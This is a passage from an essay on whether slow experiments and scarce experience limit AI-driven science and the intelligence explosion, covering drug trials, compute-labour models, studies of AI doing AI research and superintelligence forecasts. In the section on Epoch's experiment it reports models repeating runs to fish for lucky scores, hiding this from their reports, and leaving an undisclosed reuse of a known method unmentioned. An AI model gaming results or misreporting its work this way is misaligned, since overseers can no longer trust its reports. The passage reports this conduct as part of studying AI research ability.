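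Rentosertib is probably the clearest example of a drug that AI helped to create from the start. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease, and to design a molecule that blocks that protein. Getting to a candidate drug took about 18 months, according to the company, but testing it in people has taken much longer.

In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Zuojun Xu and colleagues (2025) report the drug's second stage of testing. Seventy-one patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people and the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so a larger trial is needed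 to show whether the drug works.

Another company, Recursion, learned why the larger and longer trials matter. It used AI analysis of cell images to pick out an existing compound as a possible treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. After a year, the highest dose appeared on scans to be helping, but longer follow-up didn't confirm the effect, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed with physics simulations and machine learning, has done better. In December 2025, Takeda reported that the drug had succeeded in two large final-stage trials.

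Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted successes across the industry in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024).

| Stage | What it mainly tests | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Usual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Whether people can take the drug safely | 21 of 24 | 40 to 65% |
| Phase 2 | Whether it seems to work | 4 of 10 | About the same as for AI drugs |

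The numbers are small, and companies may describe their most promising drugs as AI-discovered, but the pattern makes sense. Chemists have decades of records on which molecules are poisonous or break down too fast, so a machine can learn to avoid them. They have much less data on which proteins cause a disease, and often the only way to find out is to block one in a patient and wait. If AI doubled the success rate in phase 2, far fewer trials would fail, and that would save more time than designing the molecules faster.

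### A language model in charge of a laboratory

Some experiments are quick enough for a machine to learn from them directly. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, described one in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*. Biologists can make proteins without living cells by mixing the working parts of broken-up cells with fuel, salts and other ingredients. The cost depends on the recipe, and there are far too many recipes to try them all.

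GPT-5 designed the recipes, and Ginkgo's robots mixed them and measured how much protein each produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The cost of the protein fell 40 per cent, from the previous best of $698 a gram to $422. People prepared and loaded the ingredients and improved the laboratory procedures.

This gain came from new experience, and the model helped decide which experience to gather. It is hard to say how much of it came from the model's ideas and how much from robots that could try 6,000 mixtures per round. The task was also unusually convenient. The team worked with a single protein that glows, so a light sensor could measure the result, and each reaction takes only hours. In an experiment on ageing mice, each of the six rounds would take several years.

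### More ideas than anyone can test

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or roughly 20,000 agent-hours in all, and found a new system of enzymes that resembles CRISPR. In early October nobody yet knew what the system does, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Finding out will take experiments, as it did with CRISPR.

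Claude's share of the credit for the find is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the find was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied, in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Either way, the data came from decades of sequencing by laboratories around the world.

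A survey published the same month suggests that many scientists now have more ideas than they can test. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech report the answers of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

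These are scientists' own estimates, and a longer backlog might only mean that poor ideas have become easier to produce. The saving is also modest, since someone who does 40 hours' work in 33 is about 1.2 times as fast. But Amdahl's law predicts this sort of shift, and a better mind could help by choosing which ideas to test. A scientist with a hundred untested ideas and time for five experiments would gain little from another hundred ideas, but a great deal from a machine that could pick the best five.

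## Do experiments limit AI research itself?

Slow cell cultures and clinical trials can limit what a superintelligence achieves in medicine, but training a better language model requires neither. If AI systems can improve AI mainly by thinking, slow experiments in other sciences won't delay superintelligence. But if AI research itself depends on long or expensive experiments, Kelly's objection also applies to the intelligence explosion.

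AI research happens on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to divide, any more than mathematicians do. But they usually can't prove in advance that a new training method will work, so they have to train a model to find out, much as biologists have to run experiments.

### From an idea to a better model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more if it were trained on easy texts before difficult ones. She writes the code, trains one small model on texts in that order and another on the same texts in random order, and measures how well each predicts text it hasn't seen. If the new order does better, she repeats the comparison with larger models, because an advantage in small models can disappear in larger ones. Then she decides what to try next.

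Coming up with an idea, writing the code and making the final decision take intellectual capacity. The training runs and measurements take experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. Their results are new experience, but a company can get more of it by buying chips. Twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments at once, but an experiment that depends on the previous one's result still has to wait for it.

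AI companies need computational power for more than experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes experiment compute from inference compute, which runs the AI systems that help with the research, and training compute, which produces the next full-sized model. A shortage of any of the three could slow progress, and so could a shortage of people for the jobs that AI can't yet do.

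AI agents already do much of the work of turning a research idea into a result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) notes.

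The main ideas still came mostly from people. Researchers in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, credited people with every central idea they identified in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. Researchers who were short only of compute probably wouldn't give up nearly a third of it for help with their work, so the answers suggest that labour was still scarce, though the question was hypothetical. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to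 self-improving AI* (2026). Agent use and compute had both grown, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### A formula for labour and compute

Economists often use the following formula when production needs two inputs:

R = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R is the pace of research, L is research labour (by people or AI systems), C is experiment compute, and a is the weight on labour. ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

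Suppose a is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so R is also 1. If ρ is −1, the formula simplifies to R = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/C). A hundredfold increase in labour alone raises R only to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. If ρ is 0.5, the same increase gives R = (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)² = 30.25.

| ρ | σ | R with 10 times the labour | R with 100 times the labour | R with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
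| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The first row is Amdahl's law again. When ρ = −1 and C = 1, the formula is the same one that gave the limit on the gain from faster thinking in the drug programme, and *a* is the share of time spent thinking.

When ρ is negative, the limit also depends on *a*. If labour has a weight of 0.9 and ρ is −1, unlimited labour can raise output tenfold instead of twofold. A company with many chips and only one researcher would gain a great deal from a second researcher, even if the two inputs were strong complements. Anyone forecasting with this formula therefore needs to know which input is scarce now, as well as how easily one can replace the other.

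### What four AI companies bought

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from data on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data covered 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. If compute can easily replace people, a company should buy much more of it per employee when its price falls relative to wages.

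Their first version of the model gives σ = 2.58. At that value, companies would use about six times as much compute per employee if the price of compute halved relative to wages. In the formula above, a hundredfold increase in labour would make research about 35 times as fast. Their second version gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

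The two versions give different results because the first counts computation and the second counts experiments close in size to the company's largest model. Computation became much cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when a cheaper product can replace a more expensive one. But if the price of computation falls to a tenth while the largest model comes to need a thousand times as much of it, a full-sized experiment costs a hundred times as much as before. If companies spend a growing share of their money on something that has become so much more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

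Neither result is reliable, and the second is particularly weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, so the data can't show whether companies ever replaced such experiments with more careful thought.

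The first result is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. Whitfill and Wu say that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but a different calculation lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line. Their study is most useful for showing that we need to know whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

### Making each experiment count

Tom Davidson, who studies the intelligence explosion at the research organization Forethought, thinks AI research can probably keep speeding up without more computing power for experiments, at least for a while. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he notes that economists' estimates of ρ, which measures how easily one input can replace another, range from about −1.2 to −0.15 in other industries. If the estimate of −0.4 for American manufacturing also applied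 to AI research, the research could reach only about six times its present pace, however many superintelligent researchers joined in.

Davidson finds such a low limit implausible, for several reasons. The estimates come from industries in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, so they may be poor evidence about a millionfold change. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. A washing machine factory would presumably gain less from a similar improvement in its staff.

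Davidson's most important argument is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If better algorithms let a company train an equally capable model with half the computation, it can run twice as many experiments at that level of capability on the same chips. One objection is that the largest models also keep growing, so researchers need larger experiments. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-full-sized experiments the world could run has therefore fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms have kept improving.

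That is good evidence that researchers can manage with relatively few large experiments. It doesn't show that they could progress a hundred times as fast with the same number, because each year they also had more people and many more chips.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would then matter little in the early stages of an explosion. The exact value still matters, because a thousand times the labour would make research about 10 times as fast if ρ were −0.2 and about 32 times as fast if it were 0. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software alone will increase effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) at least 100,000-fold within a year.

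Training data might also run short. In a newsletter post, Forethought answers that better software means, by definition, getting the same abilities from less computation and data. Learning from less data is the sample efficiency that Chollet put at the centre of intelligence. But discovering a more efficient learning method still takes experiments.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how far good judgement can reduce the number of experiments needed. It gave AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every trial, wrote and ran the code. This separates judgement about experiments from programming skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 AI chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for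 each problem, and compared every model with the best human attempt.

If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Among the leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

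In the example with ρ = −1, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of research. If the new researchers also got 2.3 times as much useful experience out of each hour of computing, the limit would rise from 2 to 4.6 times the original pace, and it would keep rising as long as their judgement improved, even with a fixed supply of chips.

However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback, and one chip can't train anything close to a leading model. Reaching a known level of performance sooner is also easier than going far beyond it. The models' final scores improved much more slowly than their multipliers, taking about 15 months to double relative to the experts' scores.

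### Thorstad's doubts about runaway growth

The philosopher David Thorstad would doubt that AI could keep accelerating even with plenty of chips. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion haven't provided the strong evidence that such an extraordinary claim needs, and he gives several reasons why growth might slow.

One is that good ideas get harder to find. Computer chips have doubled in density about every two years, but by 2014 keeping up this pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Another is that a process made of many steps can go only as fast as its slowest step. A third is that large increases in computing power often bring only modest increases in performance. In chess, for example, computing power has to grow exponentially to raise a program's rating by the same number of points each year.

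The chess example is weaker than it looks, because chess ratings measure ability on a logarithmic scale. Gaining 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means the odds grow exponentially.

The best reply to the argument about ideas is that an intelligence explosion would also multiply the number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. If each doubling in density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, there would have been far more than were needed to maintain that pace, and progress would have sped up. AI could work like this, because better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips.

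The general condition comes from a second formula in Whitfill and Wu's model:

growth in A = θ × A^φ × R^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, R is research effort from the first formula, and θ is a constant. A low φ means improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, much like high recalcitrance in Bostrom's terms. A λ below 1 means researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

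Suppose that AI does the research, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, and labour can easily replace compute. R then grows along with A, and growth becomes explosive if φ + λ is above 1. For instance, if φ is 0.6 and λ is 0.7, doubling A makes it grow about 2.5 times as fast (2^1.3), so the next doubling takes less time. If φ is 0.3 and λ is 0.5, doubling A makes it grow only about 1.7 times as fast, so the next doubling takes longer.

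If labour and compute are complements, however, R stops growing once it reaches the limit that compute sets. Growth can then be explosive only if φ alone is above 1. But then a fixed team of human researchers would have set off explosive growth without any help, which seems unlikely.

Thorstad's point about harder ideas therefore doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, but his point about the slowest step might, depending on σ. Evidence on φ + λ for AI is mixed. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and says better data could change his mind.

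### Trying to invent a training method

Epoch AI has tested more directly whether AI can do the research by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. The models' training data predated that method, so they hadn't seen it.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the human method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model writes a program and learns only whether the program passed or failed. But a failed program often produces an error message with details of what went wrong. The new method shows the model this message, then uses the model's better-informed predictions to correct its original ones, so the model acts as its own teacher. It can therefore learn even when all its answers are wrong, which isn't possible with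 DeepSeek's formula.

Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. It had to think of a method, write the code, run the experiments and decide when it had finished. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent after accounting for the slowdown and excluding what broke the rules. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

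Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs so that luck would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report. Running more experiments this way can do harm, because each one is another chance to mistake noise for a discovery.

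The training data for newer models probably included descriptions of the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, without disclosing this. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several experiments gave poor results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of these attempts matched the human result.

Giving the models the idea did not solve the problem, which suggests that they lacked more than the idea. Papers leave out much of the trial and error behind a method, so reproducing one still takes experiments. Fable 5.1 did experiment, but it may have taken early failures as evidence against the method when the fault was in its own implementation.

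### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, first reported in July, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task without a score to improve. For each of two unpublished papers, they asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to write its own paper answering the central question. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when new data differ too much from what a model for analysing tables has learned. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference.

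The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered the question had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their initial hypotheses were also similar to the human authors'. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

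The agents' problems began when they tested their hypotheses. They tried ideas on small or artificial data sets and dropped them after a negative result. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they didn't work, concluded that no such signal would, which one of the human reviewers called "proof by example".

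AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults during the work. In 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have questioned the whole approach. Both agents finished with hours left and more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The study was small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a normal technology and predict slow change, co-wrote the study. But the faults were clear enough that bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, and GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes in a trial on one of the questions.

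Companies have since released several stronger models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The two studies are therefore better evidence of what was difficult for models in mid-2026 than of how long it will remain difficult.

### Capacity, judgement or experience?

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up on their best ideas after a few small tests and stopped early. A shortage of experiment compute can't explain this, because they could have run more experiments. They also had money left to spend on thinking about the results, and access to the published literature. But they lacked the judgement to see that a small negative result proves little, and that a paper they expected reviewers to reject wasn't finished.

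The researchers disagree about whether the cause was poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a tendency to stick to early conclusions. Judgement isn't wholly separate from capacity or experience. A doctoral student may abandon a good idea too early, learn of the mistake from her supervisor, and be slower to give up the next time. A sufficiently able student might have realised from the statistics alone that it was too early to give up.

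AI does much better when a computer can score the result. Anthropic had nine agents work on training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve with ideal training. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and closed 23 per cent of that gap. The agents closed 97 per cent within five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents, who worked for 800 hours in total and were free to invent new methods, but the difference is still large.

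The models do worse when they have to decide what is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' settled preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. The experts' preferences may be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better.

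A lack of practice would explain this pattern well. Developers have given models enormous amounts of practice at tasks a computer can grade, and they now excel at research tasks of that kind. The models have had much less practice at choosing a question or recognizing a dead end, because no program can grade those decisions. But we would see the same pattern if open-ended research simply required more capacity.

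A better test would be to give one agent twenty research projects in a row, have an expert review each one before the next, and let the agent keep what it learned. If its later papers were much better than its first, it had lacked experience. If the next model wrote a good paper on its first attempt, greater capacity would be the more likely explanation.

Practising AI research may be slow even for a machine. A machine can finish a game of Go and learn who won within seconds, but a research project can take days, and it may take a year to learn whether the result was important. Decisions about the largest models are the hardest to practise, because checking whether a decision was right can require another full-sized training run.

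## How does the answer change forecasts of superintelligence?

Forecasts of superintelligence often give a single year, which combines three estimates: when AI will match people, how long it will then take to become superintelligent, and how much longer it will take to transform the physical world. Suppose two forecasters both say 2045, and both expect superintelligence one year after human-level AI. One expects human-level AI in 2029 but thinks slow factories and clinical trials will then delay the transformation by fifteen years. The other thinks AI research will be slow, and expects human-level AI in 2040 and a delay of only four years.

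A need for experience could lengthen any of the three parts. Geist and Dreyfus were mainly concerned with the first, because they doubted that a machine could match people without the knowledge and skill people get from living and working. The length of the second part, the takeoff, depends on how many experiments AI research requires. Kelly's objection and Narayanan and Kapoor's are mostly about the third part. More computational power mainly shortens the first two parts, though better thinking could also shorten the third by making some experiments unnecessary.

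The first part of a forecast, when AI reaches human level, is hard to date because AI improves unevenly. In the month when a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, leading models still fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own staff. If "human-level" means as good as people at virtually everything, the date depends on the last skill AI acquires. That skill is likely to be one that takes long practice and leaves few records, so even this part of the forecast includes a guess about experience.

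### Bostrom's count of operations

In his late-1990s paper, Bostrom made a case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of this century. He estimated the brain's processing power from its roughly 10^11 neurons, with about 5,000 connections per neuron, about 100 signals per second per connection, and five bits per signal. Multiplying these gives roughly 10^17 operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated only 10^14, by comparing the retina with computer programs that detect edges in images and scaling up to the whole brain.

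The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom then worked out when the best machines would catch up.

| Estimate of the brain | Doublings needed | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Date if it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 operations per second | 6 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10^17 operations per second | 16 | 2015 | 2024 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but the dates differ by only 11 to 16 years, because exponential growth covers a factor of a thousand in ten doublings. This makes forecasts based on computational power attractive, because a forecaster can be badly wrong about the brain and still be roughly right about the date. Errors about how much experience is needed matter more, because if a skill takes ten years of practice in the real world, faster computers don't shorten that time.

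The hardware arrived on schedule. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure by 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed the higher one in 2018. The software came by a different route than Bostrom expected. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to learn enough of the brain's basic principles for engineers to copy them. He also thought that backpropagation, which trains a neural network by tracing each error back through its connections, didn't scale well beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of connections.

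The count also leaves out the computation needed for learning. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so on these estimates a brain performs between 10^23 and 10^26 operations by the age of thirty. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 to train GPT-3, which is within that range, but GPT-3 was far less capable than a thirty-year-old. How capable a mind becomes with a given amount of computation depends on its sample efficiency and on what it has to learn from.

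In 1998 Bostrom made a case for superintelligence arriving by 2033, but he never said that date was likely. In a 2008 postscript he put the chance at less than 50 per cent, explaining that there could also be a case against the date. With seven years left, his original case looks stronger than those odds suggest.

Later forecasters did include the computation needed to train an AI. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast compared it with various biological quantities, and Tom Davidson later built on her work. The LessWrong discussion *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, who finds that both forecasts came close on how much companies would spend and how far the price of computing would fall. But they expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year, and the real figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at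 the first rate and 243-fold at the second. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about one image-recognition task. Forecasters can apparently predict computing power quite well, but algorithmic progress much less well.

### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He repeated both dates at a conference in Barcelona in March 2025 and called the second conservative, according to the transcripts collected in *Ray Kurzweil*. His main evidence is still the price of computation. He said that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation as it did in 1939, which is 56 doublings, or about one every eighteen months. In 1999, he first used this trend to predict human-level AI by 2029. He recalled that most of the experts at a Stanford conference the following year thought it would take a century.

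In October 2024 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked Ray Kurzweil why the Singularity should come so long after human-level AI. Kurzweil answered that 2045 is when people will have merged with AI and become a million times more intelligent. He said this would require devices in their brains, which he expects in the 2030s. He also rejected a sudden takeoff, saying that progress would be exponential but fast enough to seem sudden.

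Much of the sixteen years between Kurzweil's dates is for the third part of his forecast, because somebody has to develop the devices, test them and put them into people. He leaves more time for this than his critics tend to notice, and Kelly could accept much of the timetable.

His medical forecast leaves much less. He expects that by about 2032, people who look after their health will gain a year of remaining life expectancy from medical progress for every year they live. He puts the current gain at four months a year, so it would have to triple in about seven years. Most drugs take years to get through human trials, so many of the drugs that could produce this gain by 2032 would have to be in trials already or about to enter them. A faster computer or an earlier takeoff wouldn't change that very much.

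The 2029 date looks plausible in December 2026, and several forecasters would now call it late. If it turns out to be right, Kurzweil will deserve a lot of credit for a prediction he made thirty years in advance and most experts rejected. But his success wouldn't show that computational power had been the main limit, because digital text, investment in AI and the number of AI researchers all grew along with the power of chips. Someone extrapolating the growth of the internet in 1999 might have picked the same year. As in the exercise survey, two explanations fit the same data. Cases where one factor changed without the others are more informative. For example, Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same computation and much more text.

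Better algorithms are a larger factor than the price of computation. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months, it grows tenfold in five years, far less than the 243-fold gain from better algorithms. Kurzweil does say that software improvements come on top of his curve. Companies have also spent far more money. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that recent gains came alongside huge infusions of money and computing power, which might not continue. If investors had lost interest in 2020, chip prices could have kept falling while AI arrived years later. A missed date wouldn't refute Kurzweil's theory if a financial crash or a deliberate pause caused the delay.

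### From the price of chips to the speed of research

The most influential recent forecasts start from how much AI is already speeding up AI research. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report by four researchers who had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

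Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, brought its forecast dates forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model implied a less than 4 per cent chance of this by November. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define that milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

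They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each point of general capability brings | July or December 2027 |
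| Run many simulated futures and keep those that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most rely on METR's estimate or on reports from Anthropic and its staff. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report as proprietary. OpenAI later published richer data about itself and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in the pace of progress. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's own contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.2 times, the figure that one of the group's calculations uses for May. Cotra, who now works at METR, says that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she wants far more and better evidence.

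Making research as a whole 1.7 times as fast would take a larger rise in the productivity of labour, because labour (people and AI agents) is only one of the inputs. In the formula for labour and experiment compute, with equal weight on each, labour has to become 5.7 times as productive if ρ is −1 and about 3 times as productive if ρ is −0.2. If ρ is −1, the speed-up can never exceed 2, so Anthropic would already be near the limit, and its gains should slow soon unless it gets more chips or better experiments. The next year of data could therefore provide good evidence of which value is closer to the truth.

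The forecast assumes a lot about "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. If taste keeps improving at the recent rate, AI will need fewer and fewer experiments, and a fixed supply of chips won't limit its progress for long. But developers can measure taste most easily on problems with quick results, and METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at open-ended judgement that takes months to check. If AI can acquire that judgement only through long practice, progress will fall below the straight-line trend before AI becomes a superhuman researcher.

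However, under the group's definition, AI could pass the milestone while people were still better at part of the job, because a company might prefer a million fast AI researchers with mediocre judgement to a few thousand brilliant people without any AI. A superhuman researcher would then arrive sooner, but its arrival would be weaker evidence that superintelligence was close.

Critics often object that limited chips would hold back the progress this group forecasts. The reply preserved in Scene Wiki's *AI 2027* is that about half of AI's progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so if work on algorithms went ten times as fast while the supply of chips stopped growing, AI as a whole would progress five times as fast. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that researchers can improve algorithms ten times as fast on the same chips, which is what the critics deny.

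### Forecasts that move by years

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times. It published *AI 2027* in April 2025. At the end of that year, its revised model forecast superintelligence for 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports. By spring 2026, the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

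*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) adopted a new method for forecasting when the automated coder will arrive. The method subtracts 1 from the factor by which AI speeds up programmers and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast today and the remainder doubles every six months, they will be 2 times as fast in six months, 3 times in a year and 5 times in eighteen months. If it doubles every twelve months instead, reaching 5 times takes three years. A small error in the doubling time, or in programmers' impressions of their own speed, therefore changes the forecast date a lot.

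These dates are for different milestones, but they have moved too much for the latest to be considered settled. Kokotajlo does have one fairly successful earlier forecast. In 2021 he wrote an imaginary history of the next five years, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander judges the part covering the years up to 2025 to be garbled in places but basically reasonable. Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*.

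Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts now say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. That would leave no time for a decade of practice, so the forecast implies that AI either doesn't need such practice or can get it much faster than people do. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks many people are now correcting for evidence that they should have taken seriously months ago.

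Academic researchers used to expect a much longer wait. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which their median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. Some respondents may have thought that a job also takes experience that no list of tasks includes, but the survey found that small changes in wording produced very different dates.

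### After the machine exists

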